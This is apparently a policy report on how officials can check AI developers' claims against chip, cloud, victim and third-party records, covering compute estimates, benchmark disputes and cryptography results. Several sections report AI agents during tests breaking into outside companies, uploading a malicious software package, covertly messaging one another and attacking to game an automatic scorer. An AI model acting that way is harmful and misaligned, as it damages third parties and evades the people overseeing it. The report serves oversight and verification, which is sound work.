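Some companies with no role in overseeing a developer keep business records that show what it did. A chip maker knows how many processors it sold, a cloud provider knows when a customer's machines were busy, and a company that an AI model has hacked may have logs of the attack. These companies made the records for their own purposes, often before the developer reported anything, so the records are unlikely to repeat the developer's mistakes. Officials can also compare a developer's public statements with one another and with its conduct.

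### From chips to training operations

Suppliers are most useful for checking how much computing power a developer used, which determines whether the state laws apply to a model. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposes a way to collect the necessary records. It was written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Under the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security would keep a registry of every American computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second, the threshold in Executive Order 14110.

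Developers would report which hardware they used for each training run. Chip makers would report large sales and the buyers' identities, cloud providers would report the type and number of chips in their data centres, and developers with large clusters would report chips they resold. Chaudhry calls comparing these reports a "first cross-check".

An official could use the registry to estimate how much training a cluster could have done:

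training operations = chips × maximum operations per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical maximum performance that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶. The registry shows that it rented 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the rating of a leading AI chip in 2023. If utilisation was 40%, the cluster could have performed

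100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

This is almost four times the declared figure. The official has to guess the utilisation, but 30% would still give 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 50% would give 3.9 × 10²⁶. The declared figure fits the records only if the chips worked at about 10% of their maximum, or if they trained this model for 23 days and did something else for the other 67.

The company may well have spent those 67 days serving customers, running small experiments or repeating a failed run. The official can now ask what it did in that time and use the cloud provider's usage records to help check the answer. The records may not settle the question, because some training looks much like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates text while it practises tasks, much as it does when it serves customers.

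The estimate is also rough. Many chips can perform twice as many operations per second in a less precise number format, so an official who used the wrong rating would be off by a factor of two. This method can expose a tenfold understatement but not one of 20%.

The same calculation can reveal undeclared hardware. Even at 100% utilisation, the cluster could have performed only 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A developer that declared 2 × 10²⁷ operations must have used other machines or trained for longer.

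Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, study how rival states could check each other's large-scale computing. They separate two tasks that a national regulator also faces: verifying that a developer used its declared computing power as it said, and verifying that no large amount went undeclared. The second task is easier at home than in a hostile country, because a large data centre needs planning permission and a grid connection. But a developer can also rent chips abroad, where a domestic registry would miss them.

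Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data moving between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues warn that people could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Chaudhry's "second cross-check", which would rely on features in the chips to confirm where they are and how they are used, therefore depends on technology that needs more work. A regulator that wanted to start next year would have to combine business records with information from employees.

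Suppliers aren't always independent of the developer. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to AI developers in which they have invested. For these companies, an official would also want records from chip manufacturers or electricity suppliers.

### Why computing power is a poor guide to ability

Chip records can confirm or contradict a developer's account of how much training it did, when and on which machines. They reveal nothing about test results or safeguards, and little about what the model can do. Baker and colleagues point out that even if officials can prove a model used fewer than a given number of operations, a separate analysis is still needed of whether that limit addresses the danger.

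Chip records cannot capture differences in how models behave, as two OpenAI models suggest. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, an internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but it had been trained to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. Records of computing power would probably have given an official little reason to worry more about one than the other. The difference in the models' behaviour is only suggestive, because both were tested with reduced safeguards.

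### How Hugging Face exposed an attack by OpenAI's models

A company that a model has attacked can show what the model did outside a test. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network and obtained internal data and credentials. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. Its account therefore could not have come from OpenAI, which made it especially valuable as corroboration.

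OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems, which staff did not at first connect with the attack. A day later, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation. Neither company had established the link until they compared records.

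When OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was correct, and OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first, but it did not say that its own alert had come six days after the main attack ended. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the breach only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told. OpenAI gave the full sequence of dates in its August report.

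Hugging Face published a more detailed account in late July. It disclosed the exact dates of the attack and counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). It also said that the agents had used a system hosted by another company. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the cloud company Modal then identified the system as one of its customers'. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed four accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI did not name the services, but after Modal's statement officials knew which company to ask about one of them.

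By then, Hugging Face's account was less independent, because OpenAI had contributed to it. A hacked company may also want to play down the damage to reassure customers, or to keep a good relationship with the developer. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for cyber defenders, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saying OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Delangue nevertheless asked OpenAI to publish redacted records of what its agents had done, according to Fortune (2026).

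Those records mattered because Hugging Face could see only the attack itself, not the warning signs that came before it. OpenAI's August report traced the problem back to May, when agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and found a way onto the internet. Staff found the agents' improvised message board after an alert on 27 June but decided the test could continue.

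They also could not show why the agents attacked. OpenAI first said that the agents had wanted the solutions to a hacking test. In a 4 August letter to the company, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states also described an attempt to steal an answer key. But METR and Redwood Research, which studied about 1,300 agent transcripts at OpenAI's invitation, found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look properly earned (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

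An official who treated the states' letter as confirmation of the first explanation would probably have been counting OpenAI's early account twice.

### Intrusions that victims did not report

Hugging Face noticed an attack that lasted days and involved hundreds of agents, but smaller intrusions are easier to miss. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two of the three affected organisations had not detected anything, and that Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

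In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. PyPI therefore had evidence of the incident long before Anthropic disclosed it, but had no obvious reason to connect the package with an AI developer's test.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026), Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had hacked. Withholding the names may protect the organisations from embarrassment or further attacks, but it prevents outsiders from asking them what happened. A regulator could request the names in confidence and compare the victims' logs with Anthropic's account.

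Even then, the victims could not have corrected Anthropic's early explanation of its models' behaviour. In July the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

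Meta disclosed less about its incident. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, an exclusive in The Information, reported the incident, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it on 5 August. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the firm that tested its model. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement brief and vague, and the victim remained unnamed. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had promised a full retrospective.

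Google's case emerged last. Its Gemini models hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, and the public first learned of it from *The Wall Street Journal* in September. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that Google then confirmed the report, and that Gemini reportedly took no information. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google of keeping the incidents quiet for months. Officials would need to know when Google found out, because discovering the incidents in August would put it in a different position from having known in May.

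| Developer | First public account | Developer's public acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, 16 July, without knowing whose model it was | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July | 30 July; a fourth incident in September |
| Meta | The Information, early August | 5 August |
| Google | *The Wall Street Journal*, September | September |

The table leaves out a separate incident, which British government testers reported on 4 August and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions. Only one of the four developers' cases became public through a victim, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a developer has had no incidents.

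Regulators might have learned of some cases sooner through a shared supplier. The *Journal*, quoted by Willison (2026), reported that Irregular was also involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic told Irregular about its three incidents on 27 July. If a regulator had then asked Irregular which other developers it tested for and requested the test records, the regulator might have learned about Google's incidents more than a month before the newspaper reported them. Irregular would have had reason to be cautious, because it could lose customers and be blamed for the errors, so a regulator might need the power to demand such records.

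### Press reports and incident databases

News reports and public databases can alert officials to incidents that companies have not reported, but they are much less useful for counting incidents or judging their severity. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI and uses AI to summarise it. Its two entries for the Meta incident conflict. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records harm to property because the model altered another company's systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred.

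An official who counted entries would record two incidents, and one who read only the second entry would think the model had done no harm. Both summaries probably come from the same short statement by Meta. Officials can use the monitor to find incidents, but should then check the original statement and, if possible, contact the victim. Baker and colleagues similarly treat open-source information and satellite images as weaker supplements to their six layers.

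### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Comparing a company's own statements takes almost no resources. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

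In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (used here to mean AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports the remark, which at first sight contradicts the October report.

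Both statements can be true if research has become harder. Suppose human researchers and additional computing power used to raise the capability index by ten points a year. They now raise it by only six, because the easy improvements are gone, and AI's help adds the other four. AI is then a major factor in the gains, although the index rises no faster than before. The interview may also have referred to work that was too recent for the October report.

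Neither possibility shows that the statements are consistent, but both suggest that an official should ask Google DeepMind how much slower its research would have been last quarter without AI. The steady index doesn't measure this, and neither does the share of code that AI wrote. The company would have to estimate the speed-up directly, as Anthropic did in its private risk report, and show how it reached the figure.

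### A complaint about OpenAI's safety framework

Watchdog groups can compare what a company promised with what it did. SB 53 makes this more useful, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks the law. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and rated it as its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting in place the safeguards its framework required for a model with that rating.

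OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to Fortune (2026). It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods. The company said its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. The Midas Project countered that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law.

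The group could base its complaint on the framework and OpenAI's description of the release, without a leak or access to the model. But those documents could not settle the dispute. Lawyers can argue about what the framework required, but someone with access to the model would have to test whether it could work independently for long periods. The Attorney General could ask OpenAI for the tests behind its answer and have independent specialists repeat them. The state could also reduce such disputes by asking developers to clarify ambiguous safeguards before release, when they do not yet know which interpretation will suit them best.

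## What happened when several parties checked the same claim about an AI model?

The Midas Project and OpenAI argued about GPT-5.3-Codex without any outside test of how long the model could work alone. Other claims have received several outside checks, including those about one model's hacking ability, an attack on encryption and a mathematics score. None of these checks exposed a lie, but an official who heard only the headline of each claim could still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

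### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for a general release because of its hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting flaws, which are separate skills that an attacker needs. For example, a model might notice that a program copies more text into memory than it has made room for. To exploit that flaw, it must then work out exactly what to send so that the excess text gives it control of the machine.

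At first, outsiders had little to check. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, according to a daily.dev summary of Anthropic's technical post, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a critic who objected that nobody else could evaluate the model and that the role people had played in the discoveries was unclear.

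The people who then checked the claim had very different access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received the model early, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It had run the same tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with older ones. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations up to $100 million of free use of the model so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relied on public evidence, including those organisations' reports. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted entries in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that Anthropic's models had found.

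The parties' evidence agreed best on exploitation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

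AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens would probably have done better.

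Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Anthropic also came to stress exploitation. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company had been most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

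The findings from Anthropic, AISI and Epoch AI overlap, so they should not be counted as three separate confirmations. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump in its index to four tests, including one from AISI and one from Anthropic. It took other scores from developers' reports on their own models. The index is still useful because it puts scattered results on one scale, but an official who has already counted AISI's tests should give it less weight than a new experiment, since it partly relies on the same evidence.

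### Did the model find more flaws, or did people search harder?

The practical gain in finding flaws was much less clear. By June, every public test of that skill was too easy to distinguish between the best models, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws, but Glasswing also paid for a great deal of extra searching. If an older model found flaws in proportion to the money spent on it, 3.6 times the spending would have produced the same rise even if the model had not improved. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give both models the same software and budget.

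The organisations with access gave mixed evidence. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, although the model had not found any entirely new kind of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but its claim covered OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Epoch AI warns that these organisations were not neutral, because Anthropic gave them free use of the model.

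In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that turned out to be false. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left for even a much better tool to find.

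Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. A model that can build a working exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people time. Cloudflare and the curl maintainers both remarked on the low number of false positives, which is surprising in curl's case given the four false reports.

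The two skills were easy to confuse. Willison (2026) wrote on 14 April that AISI's analysis backed up Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally effective at identifying vulnerabilities. But AISI's tasks required the model to find and exploit weaknesses in specially prepared targets. Success on these tasks is good evidence that a model can carry out an attack, but weak evidence of how many more flaws than its predecessors it would find in ordinary software.

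Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, about 4% had been fixed. Finding flaws makes people safer only if someone repairs them, so this is a useful correction to any claim that the programme had already secured the software. It is a poor measure of the model's skill, though, because repairs depend on the maintainers, who may have had thousands of reports to read. VulnCheck also relied on Anthropic's own entries, so its count could not show whether the ledger was complete.

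### Two versions under one name

Some of the disagreement arose because people had tested different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version from a much stronger one that Glasswing participants received on 7 April. Several published tests had used the early version, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sceptics who concluded that the two companies' models were equal were right about the early version but wrong about the one in use. Some of the tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

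AISI seems to have had the same problem. In AISI's first round of tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that represents industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI then tested a newer version, which completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six. Epoch AI identifies this version as the one Glasswing participants had received in April. If that is right, the results AISI published in April understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic's partners were already using, even though AISI had reported its own tests accurately.

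The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least that large, in either direction, could appear in about a quarter of such comparisons even if both versions were equally good. AISI's later result is more convincing because the newer version also completed a network that the earlier one had failed to complete.

### Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography

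Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore chosen replacements, including ML-KEM, which protects the exchange of secret keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking either standard is roughly like finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is very hard in so many dimensions. Their lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption more efficient but might also give an attacker a shortcut.

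On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers whose results came from unreleased Claude models. One proved that a quantum computer could exploit the extra structure in some lattices to solve certain problems much faster than any known method, if the problems were large enough. The others strengthened the case for lattices without that structure. Anthropic said the attack had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards but posed no practical threat, according to a Reuters report quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026).

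Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Several of those cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 specialists. CIRG published its assessment on the same day as the papers, which made the proofs available to anyone.

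A rival or a government could check the proofs and get the same answer without having to trust Anthropic, because the company had written them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to compare that statement with the wording in the paper. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that AI models had done this.

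A correct proof that an attack exists does not show that anyone could carry it out. That depends on how much the attack costs against the lattices that people actually use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, with smaller factors left out, as roughly

n^(p(k) × log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component of the lattice, k is the number of components, and p(k) is a polynomial, such as k² or k⁴.

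Suppose first that p(k) were 1, and take logarithms to base 2. When n doubled from 256 to 512, the computation required would rise from 256⁸ (2⁶⁴) to 512⁹ (2⁸¹). If it grew as 2ⁿ, it would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Growth as slow as in the first case would alarm a cryptographer because making the components larger would add little protection.

But p(k) is not 1. If it were k⁴, to take an invented example, it would be 16 for the smallest version of ML-KEM, which has two components of size 256. The attack would then take 2 to the power of 64 × 16, or 2¹⁰²⁴, operations. The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add more components, which is the change that increases the number of operations fastest.

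CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The best known attacks need vastly less computation, but they are also far from feasible. In news reports, Otto said the number of operations needed had at least 302 digits, and Martin said it was far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. These are the same lower limit, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, and both came from the panel, so they count as one estimate.

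### Where the cryptographers differed

Other specialists agreed that the standards were safe for now. Cloudflare published *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) within hours of the papers. It had a commercial reason to reassure people, since ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches its network, but readers could check its reasoning against the papers. Writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the speed-up applies to components far larger than those in the standards.

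The most worried early reading came from the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, who had not yet seen the paper and started from its leaked title. In his blog post *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were not really post-quantum at all, but that current encryption was in no imminent danger. After Anthropic released the paper, he added that the computation required also grew exponentially with a polynomial in the number of components, and that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether someone could improve that part.

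Nobody can yet prove how far the attack will improve. CIRG expects progress soon but leaves open whether it will make the standards easier to break, and Ryan expected NIST to need weeks or months to work out the implications. Lean can't help predict this because it only checks finished proofs.

The advice differed more than the assessments. Ryan told companies already using the new standards to do nothing for the moment, because rushed changes to their systems could introduce mistakes. CIRG recommended using the highest security level each application could support and combining encryption methods based on different mathematics. It also wanted NIST to approve more alternatives. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

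These instructions are compatible because a bank that has already switched is in a different position from one that has not. But NIST published no calculation with its statement, so an outsider cannot tell whether the agency worked out the cost itself or relied on the panel. Its conclusion has official authority but may not be an independent confirmation.

NIST's statement of confidence also seems to cover only the published work, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the day before NIST's statement, US agencies said AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect some cryptography now in use.

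In the second case, outsiders had no paper to check and relied on hints. Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed privately on the findings, advised people to assume that two common kinds of encryption were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier cited an unnamed source, and the programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred a likely target from the methods the NSA flagged in its guidance. An official would need to know whether the chief executive's briefing and Schneier's source went back to the same disclosure before counting them as separate evidence. Valsorda's inference is easier to assess because he showed how he reached it.

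An earlier result was easier to confirm because people could try the attack themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that researchers using Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work needed to recover a key from the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Anthropic published code for testing the attack on fresh keys, and HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew their method the same month. Their agreement was especially strong evidence because they had the most to lose.

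### OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had created with the help of professional mathematicians. No other model had scored above 2%. At first nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the result, because the company had not released the model.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own score for the model, about 10%. Both organisations found that o3 could solve some problems that earlier models could not, but one score was more than twice the other.

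Epoch AI suggested several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have given the model better supporting software or let it use more computing power on each problem. OpenAI had also probably used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a newer set of 290. The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released version for practical use and speed.

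The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the newer set contained all 180 and the model failed every one of the 110 additions, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Some of the remaining difference must then have come from the model, the computing power or the software. Luck is an unlikely explanation with so many problems.

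A separate test also suggests that the model had changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test based on visual puzzles, had measured the December version at 76% on its cheaper setting. The released version scored 53% on a medium setting. The foundation reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released model was different and smaller. The settings were not identical, but the foundation tested both versions itself.

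Epoch AI's position was awkward because OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. A critic could reasonably suspect that the December model had seen the answers, although there is no evidence that it had. The best way to find out would be to test it on problems that OpenAI had never received. Bias toward OpenAI seems a less likely problem, since a tester that wanted to please its funder is unlikely to have published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's.

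Besides the headline score of 25%, OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025). The 25% claim could therefore be correct for a model given a great deal of computing power and still mislead a customer who expected the same performance from the product on sale.

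### Comparing the cases

| | Mythos Preview | Lattice attack | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | A leap in finding and exploiting software flaws | A faster quantum attack in theory, with no practical threat | Over 25% on FrontierMath |
| Outside access | The model for AISI and partners, public data for others | Early drafts for some, then papers and proofs for everyone | None until release, then the public product |
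| Agreement | A large gain in exploiting flaws | The standards are not broken | A large advance on models from before December 2024 |
| Difference | The practical gain in finding flaws | Future risk, and what users should do now | 25% against 10% |
| Likely reason | More spending on searches, and different versions | Unknown scope for improvement, and advice for different readers | Different version, settings and problems |
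| First outside result | About a week after the announcement | Two weeks after the drafts, on the day of publication | Four months after the claim, two days after release |

The lattice proofs were the easiest part of these claims to check independently, because anyone could run the computer check without asking Anthropic. Assessing the threat depended more on people's judgement. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, first announced the review group but said it was independent of Anthropic. The group's website did not explain how it would choose which incidents to review.

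CIRG's published member list includes Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, who helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. People who design standards know them best but also have a reason to defend them. In this case, the panel predicted that the attack would improve and asked for alternatives, which one would not expect from a group protecting its own work.

AISI depended on Anthropic to supply the model, so its tests may have measured an older version, no matter how independent the testers were. METR similarly depended on the company for evidence. In the o3 case, the tester had a financial link to the developer, but it could use the released product without special permission, and it published an unwelcome result.

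The quick checks were possible because AISI already had its simulated networks and Epoch AI already had FrontierMath, so each needed only a model to test. Evidence of real-world effects took much longer. Epoch AI needed two months of flaw records before it could say much about Glasswing, and VulnCheck's figures on repairs came about seven months after the announcement. A government that must decide within 30 days of receiving a model will usually have test scores but little evidence of practical effects.

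Few official decisions clearly changed as a result. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview before AISI published anything. AISI planned harder tests with active defences, and it has had to revise its estimate of how fast hacking ability grows. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling every eight months and in February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Executive Order 14409, which includes a classified hacking benchmark, followed in June, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the British results influenced it. The o3 discrepancy led to no known government action.

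NIST kept its lattice standards but decided to move away from older encryption faster. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had set out the agency's transition plan only in October, and by early December NIST was promising a faster timetable. The lattice attack is unlikely to have been the main reason, since a possible weakness in the new standards is a poor reason to adopt them faster. A more likely cause is the undisclosed findings that reportedly led the NSA to ask AI companies to pause their cryptography research. If so, findings that the public could not check influenced the timetable more than the lattice attack, which was the best-checked result.

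## How can one government office put conflicting reports together?

The cryptographers who checked Anthropic's lattice papers published their conclusions, so anyone could compare them. But reports about a dangerous capability are usually confidential, and developers, employees and testers may send them to different agencies that never compare them. A coordinator is a government office that receives reports from all these sources, compares them and passes them to agencies that can act.

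### Two designs

In June 2024 a group of policy researchers published a detailed design for such an office, after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They borrowed the idea from software security, where people who find a flaw often report it privately so that someone can fix it before attackers learn of it. Under their design, Congress would require developers to report dual-use capabilities, and contractors, outside researchers, government testers and whistleblowers could report them too.

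The coordinator would sort the reports and send each serious one to a working group for the kind of risk it describes. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services would lead the group on biological weapons, and CISA would lead the group on cyberattacks. The coordinator itself would handle risks that no existing agency covers, such as models that act outside human control.

The researchers estimated that the office would cost about $8 million and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. Of that money, $6 million would pay for 15 staff, at $400,000 each, and most of the rest would pay for secure computer systems. Each report would cost between $8,000 and $80,000, and at the upper volume each employee would handle five or six a month. The volume is plausible, since ten companies each reporting on five capabilities every quarter would submit 200 reports a year, and other sources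 would add to that.

This budget covers reading and sorting reports but not testing models. The researchers wanted Congress to fund tests separately, through what is now CAISI. They also noted that there was no clear way to settle disagreements between a developer and its contractor over how serious a finding was. They called for a way to verify that reports are complete and accurate, but did not design one. An office that investigates conflicts would need a larger budget or testers on loan.

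Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposed the second design, an AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange classified information. Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, would start with biological risks, because companies and the government have no established way to share information about them.

| | Coordinator (2024) | AI Threat Fusion Center (2026) |
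|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Developers, evaluators, outside researchers, employees | AI companies and intelligence agencies |
| Flow of information | Mostly from finders to agencies that can act | Both ways between companies and government |
| Control | A government office | Shared by government and companies |
| Estimated cost | About $8 million a year | None given |

The fusion centre could help a developer design better tests by telling it what real weapons programmes have tried. It is less suited to checking the developer's reports, because Hersman describes no role for employees who dispute their company's account, and companies would help govern the centre that receives their reports. A coordinator could instead compare the reports and ask the centre for help when resolving a conflict requires classified knowledge.

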